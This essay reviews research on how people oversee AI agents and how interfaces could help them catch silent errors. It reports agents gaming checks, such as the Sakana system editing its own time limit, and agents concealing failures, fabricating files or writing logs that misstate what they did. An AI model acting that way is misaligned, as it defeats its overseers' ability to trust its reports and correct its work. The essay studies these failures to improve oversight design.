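An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a database. Its user sets a goal in ordinary language. The agent breaks the goal into steps, carries them out, changes its plan when something fails, and reports back. This is supervisory control, but the user hands over more than the operator of a tank does. Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, that the user delegates both the work and part of the judgement about how to do it.

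Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add discount codes to an online shop. She may first set limits, such as a list of files the agent must not delete. She then reads its plan and perhaps corrects it. While the agent works, she can watch a log of its commands and comments, and interrupt. At the end she gets a summary, test results and a *diff*, which marks every line of code that changed. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers did some oversight at each of these stages, but rarely while the agent was running.

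### Cues that came with doing the work

A programmer who writes the code herself knows which part gave her trouble and which solutions she abandoned. If a junior colleague writes it, she may see him hesitate or spend all day on something that should take an hour. He may show her a rough draft or ask a question that reveals a misunderstanding. Researchers have observed the loss of some of these tacit signals when an AI agent writes the code, while the loss of others is inferred by analogy with human teams.

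| Cue | What it can reveal | Evidence that agents remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity from having written the work | Where to look when something breaks | Developers reported losing it |
| Hesitation | The worker is unsure | One developer complained that an agent sounded confident even when it was wrong |
| Pace | The worker is stuck | Partly survives, since some developers treat a long run as a warning |
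| Rough drafts | A wrong direction, while there is time to change it | One user reported less back-and-forth before the finished result |
| Dead ends | Which options failed, and why | Mostly inferred: a log may record them, but developers seldom read it closely |
| A colleague's questions | A gap in the instructions | Inferred by analogy |

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom used agents daily. One spent quite a while on a change as small as a font size because the agent had written the code. Another compared reviewing an agent's code to reading somebody else's handwriting.

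A few developers suspected trouble when a run took unusually long or a conversation went on for many turns. One had noticed that after half an hour to an hour, an agent started doing things nobody had asked for. So running time is a tacit signal that people can still pick up when AI stands between them and the system, though it helps only those who know how long such a task normally takes.

It may also be harder to use with several agents at once. In a blog post for the Swedish research institute RISE, Laurynas Adomaitis describes a colleague who can have seven agents running in parallel, each in its own text window. The windows don't show how far each agent has got or how one agent's decision affects another's work. This is one practitioner's experience, but it resembles the complaint of the Finnish operators who could no longer take in their plant at a glance.

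### What people check instead

The developers used shortcuts to review finished work. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that they "looked legit".

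Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Developers also varied them with the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. But 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are quick to review afterwards. That may be why so few developers watched the agents at work.

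*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how many faults the shortcuts let through, which interviews can't show. In the study, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a *silent defect* that the checks missed.

Participants readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects and were still highly confident. Some of those who missed a defect had run general checks that could not have revealed it, and others had seen evidence of it and misread it. An employer who counted clicks or asked overseers how attentive they felt would therefore learn little about how many faults the overseers were catching.

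A silent defect resembles the leak in the automated tank because the quantity that people watch stays normal, but unlike the leak, the defect has nothing compensating for it. Passi and Singh describe a closer parallel in a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate scientific research. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the finished results would not have known about the problem.

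Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful checking. One said she had examined an agent's work at first and stopped once it kept doing a good job. Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. But some people knowingly skipped checks because they had decided that a task wasn't worth the effort, and one called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. A better display would not change that decision unless it also made checking easier.

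### Reading the agent's own account

People can look for lost cues in the log of an agent's steps, but the log can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents worked together to find the two US presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read, longer than most people would spend checking the answer to a trivia question.

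A log can also be wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people an agent that operates a web browser. Together, the participants and the agent got one of nine pizza orders wrong, as well as five of ten recipe collections and ten of twelve calculations of a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. These counts exclude runs that hit time limits or technical problems. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart when the cart in the browser held only two.

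In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to a section of appetiser recipes, although the section's heading was visible on the page. A person looking for recipes would probably have noticed the heading. The overseers could have seen it too, but they had less reason to study a page the agent had already dealt with.

The researchers then compared three ways of summarising a finished run, again with 12 people. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary organised around the task's specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's approach was reasonable, so an overview of the process could make a mistake more convincing.

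For the last study, the team built an interface that stated the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. It was the closest any of these studies came to a constraint display. Twelve participants found errors faster with it (*g* = −0.65; negative means less time), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These figures are rough because there were so few participants, but the rise in confidence is worrying.

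### Checking the method in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a team of biologists and computer scientists who test coding agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. The team runs the agents under fixed conditions, without watching them continuously, and then examines the results, logs and failures.

In one task, an agent had to analyse how fast fruit flies walked with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Its results fell within the allowed margin, and the team first counted the run as a success. When they reviewed the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group.

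An agent can get the right answer by luck, so checking the answer alone can't show whether its method was sound. For example, if three flies walk at 8, 12 and 16 millimetres per second, their average speed is 12, the same as the middle fly's. An agent that measured only the middle fly would report the correct average, but with either of the others it would be wrong by a third.

In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. As a quick visual check, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs as two lines. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they rise together, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong, whatever the agent reports.

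This plot works like the mass balance of the tank. It shows a constraint that comes from the fly's body rather than the agent's plan, and the researcher can see at once when the data break it. However, he also described an error the plot would miss. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them without adjusting will shift every label by one frame of video. The plot will still look fine because the legs still alternate.

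### Oversight as a job

Even people who know the work well may not know what overseeing it involves. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with four groups of three people who had grading experience in computer science or psychology. Each person had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began regrading the answers and found this slow and frustrating. Some blamed the format, which looked like the exams they were used to marking.

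The groups then designed the interfaces they would have liked, with ways to sort out unusual or borderline answers, measures of the AI's confidence, and reasons for its grades. They also wanted contact with other people, and one group invented a "Board of Shame" where graders could share strange answers. These were preferences after one short session, and nobody tested whether the designs would help people find more errors.

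Some of the same researchers later studied real oversight work over a whole term (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*). They used action research, in which researchers change a working arrangement and study what happens. Eight university tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant for 159 statistics students. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on the assistant's behaviour. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

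The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. In week 9, the researchers added features such as a filter for choosing conversations and a page where tutors could share them. They also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions, the only time during the term that the comments affected the assistant. The tutors liked the filter and the shared page best. They had already been passing anonymised conversations to each other through private channels, restoring a missing cue for themselves as the bank staff had done when they kept writing paper tickets.

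The tutors remained unsure whether their comments mattered. They also had no agreed standard, and one realised he had criticised something in one conversation and the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can help people discuss a standard but can't supply one. The study examined the tutors' experience of the work, not how many errors they caught, and the learning assistant answered questions rather than carrying out long tasks. But an agent's supervisor will face the same difficulty whenever nobody has decided what counts as good work.

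### The argument that oversight wears people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more material than a person can read and repeatedly ask for permission, so people stop paying attention to what they approve. They also lose the skills they need to judge the agents' work, as Bainbridge feared plant operators would.

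Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train agents on users' reactions, a step that has no counterpart in a level controller. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make the next user even less careful about approving.

They propose several remedies. An agent could finish a sensible unit of work and present all the changes together, instead of asking about each one. Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. Employers could plant known errors to test whether overseers catch them, and have people regularly do the task without AI. Auditors could compare an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions.

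One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also argue that better explanations will not be enough, because people seldom study explanations closely and an explanation can be wrong. They doubt that training agents to follow human preferences will remove the need for oversight, because people often prefer fluent and agreeable answers.

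Some parts of this argument have more support than others. Several of the studies above found approval without proper review. The evidence that AI use weakens people's skills is more preliminary and varied, and includes users' own reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing. The training loop is a prediction, and none of the studies in this section measured whether the same overseers became worse at catching errors over months of use.

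Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that oversight collapses suddenly when understanding falls below a minimum level. They argue that an AI that delivers finished work removes the intermediate points at which people would have questioned an assumption or tested an unusual case. That is plausible, but they don't measure the threshold or show that the decline is abrupt.

### Mapping an agent's work

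In *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, Simões-Marques (2026) proposes using ecological interface design to keep supervisors informed. The supervisor would see a live map of the agent's work at four levels instead of a progress bar. The table applies these levels to the agent adding discount codes to a shop.

| Level | What it would show | In the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the person wants | Customers can use discount codes |
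| Abstract function | The agent's plan and reasoning | Check the code, then reduce the price |
| Generalised function | The tools it uses | File editor, database, test program |
| Physical form | The data and code involved | The changed lines and the new database table |

The agent would also stop at *semantic checkpoints* to ask the developer to approve its interpretation of the goal before it acts. If it had assumed that customers could combine several codes, the developer could correct it before it wrote anything. Simões-Marques also suggests showing how certain the agent is and which alternatives it rejected, which might restore a signal similar to a colleague's hesitation.

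Simões-Marques reports no test of the proposal. The proposal also differs from Vicente and Rasmussen's method in that its abstract level contains the agent's own plan instead of physical laws. A supervisor could see that every step serves the plan and still not know whether the plan was right or whether the agent had followed it. For the leaking tank, the equivalent display would show the controller's intentions without the mass balance.

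### Whether the method transfers

An agent's task mostly lacks the conservation laws that an ecological display of a plant relies on. The task's boundaries are the user's goals, the agent's permissions and the tests its work must pass. People set these boundaries and can set them badly. A test that omits the important case will pass even if the code gets that case wrong, whereas a mass balance accounts for all the water if the meters are accurate.

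Some digital work does have something close to a conservation law. Suppose an agent cleans a list of 10,000 customer records and returns 9,400, after removing 350 duplicates. Then

missing = records in − records out − records removed on purpose = 10,000 − 9,400 − 350 = 250.

A display could draw this as the same kind of shape as the tank's balance, with a sloping side to show the 250 missing records. People could then see the loss even if no one had predicted its cause.

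The reading also has to be independent of the controller. A flow meter measures the water whatever the level controller does, but an agent's summary comes from the system being supervised. A separate program would have to count the duplicates, because the agent could report 600 and the gap would close, just as the tank's gap closed when the display calculated the outflow instead of measuring it. In the pizza order, a display that read the cart directly would have shown two items.

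Another premise is that designers can analyse the system beforehand. Engineers know what equipment a plant contains, and it stays much the same for years. An agent may clean data in the morning and book travel in the afternoon, so nobody can spend three months on each task as the analyst of the nuclear condenser did. The user could write out the constraints each time, but that would remove much of the benefit of delegating. The biologists had a related argument about how much of the method to put in an agent's instructions. The agent had to guess if they included too little, but including too much meant doing the difficult part themselves.

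A designer could begin with constraints that apply to many tasks and that other software can measure:

| Constraint | Where an independent reading comes from | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of time or money | Scheduler or bill | An agent that is stuck or doing far more than expected | Wrong work that is quick and cheap |
| Permissions | Access records | Attempts to reach data outside the task | Misuse of permitted data |
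| Files changed | Version history | Edits in places the task should not affect | A wrong edit in the right file |
| Test results | Tests the agent cannot change | Failures that the tests cover | Silent defects |
| Record counts | A separate count of inputs and outputs | Lost or duplicated data | Wrong values in the right number of records |

These readings are useful only if the agent can't alter them. The Sakana system could try to extend its time limit because the limit was in code it could edit. A budget display should take its figure from a source the agent can't write to.

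The last column matters because many of the failures in these studies belong there. In the fly example, the agent had in effect copied one fly's data to represent all of them, so a simple count might have looked correct. Counting distinct flies would have exposed the shortcut, but someone would first have had to think of doing that. The leg plot did better at its task because an expert had found a constraint in the subject itself. There may be many such constraints when an agent analyses measurements of the physical world. A travel plan or a piece of writing depends more on what the user wants, and the evidence for ecological displays is as weak for these tasks as for other intent-driven domains.

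### An agent that speaks up

An agent could instead remark on problems, like Norman's imagined first officer, who mentions that he keeps having to correct something. For example, it could say that a supplier's website would not load and that it had used last month's prices instead. This would reveal the dead end and give the person a chance to correct the agent. Unlike a display, a remark like this doesn't require a designer to have listed the possible problems in advance.

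People seem to like the idea when asked about it. Three of the four workshop groups wanted an AI they could talk to as a colleague, to understand its grades and share responsibility. Faas and colleagues warned that a humanlike AI might also bias the overseer. People may be less keen on unrequested offers of help. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) compared imagined situations in which ChatGPT or a human colleague offered to help with a project, either on request or unprompted. It concluded that unprompted help from AI can feel threatening and backfire. But people might still welcome an AI that admits trouble with its own work, which is different from offering to take over theirs.

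Wording also matters, because a supervisor has to understand a remark quickly. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) describes an experiment on how people supervising drones under time pressure interpret an AI assistant's alerts. Each participant completed 20 trials with one of two versions of the assistant. Experiments like this can show how an assistant should phrase a warning, but not whether an agent will report a problem it caused.

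That is the bigger problem, because the first officer's remark is useful only if it is honest. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by substituting other sources for ones they could not reach or by fabricating files. An agent may also fail to mention a problem because it has not noticed it.

A second agent could take the role of the other crew member. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study already gave two different agents the same task and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing agents this way may catch a mistake that only one of them makes. But two agents that learned from similar data might make the same mistake, and their agreement would then make it more convincing.

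An agent that made too many remarks would be like Norman's back-seat driver. Adomaitis describes an experiment in which several agents worked for two weeks on a large piece of software with little human involvement. The agents got stuck in loops when every intermediate result had to be perfect before the next step could begin, and made progress only once they could continue with imperfect code and repair it later. If an agent reported every imperfection along the way, people would have trouble finding the few that mattered.

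Software could check some remarks against the raw log, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for summaries. If an agent reports reading five sources but the log shows that two never opened, the software would alert the supervisor. False remarks are easier to catch this way than missing ones, because someone must decide which logged events deserved a mention before the software can detect an omission.
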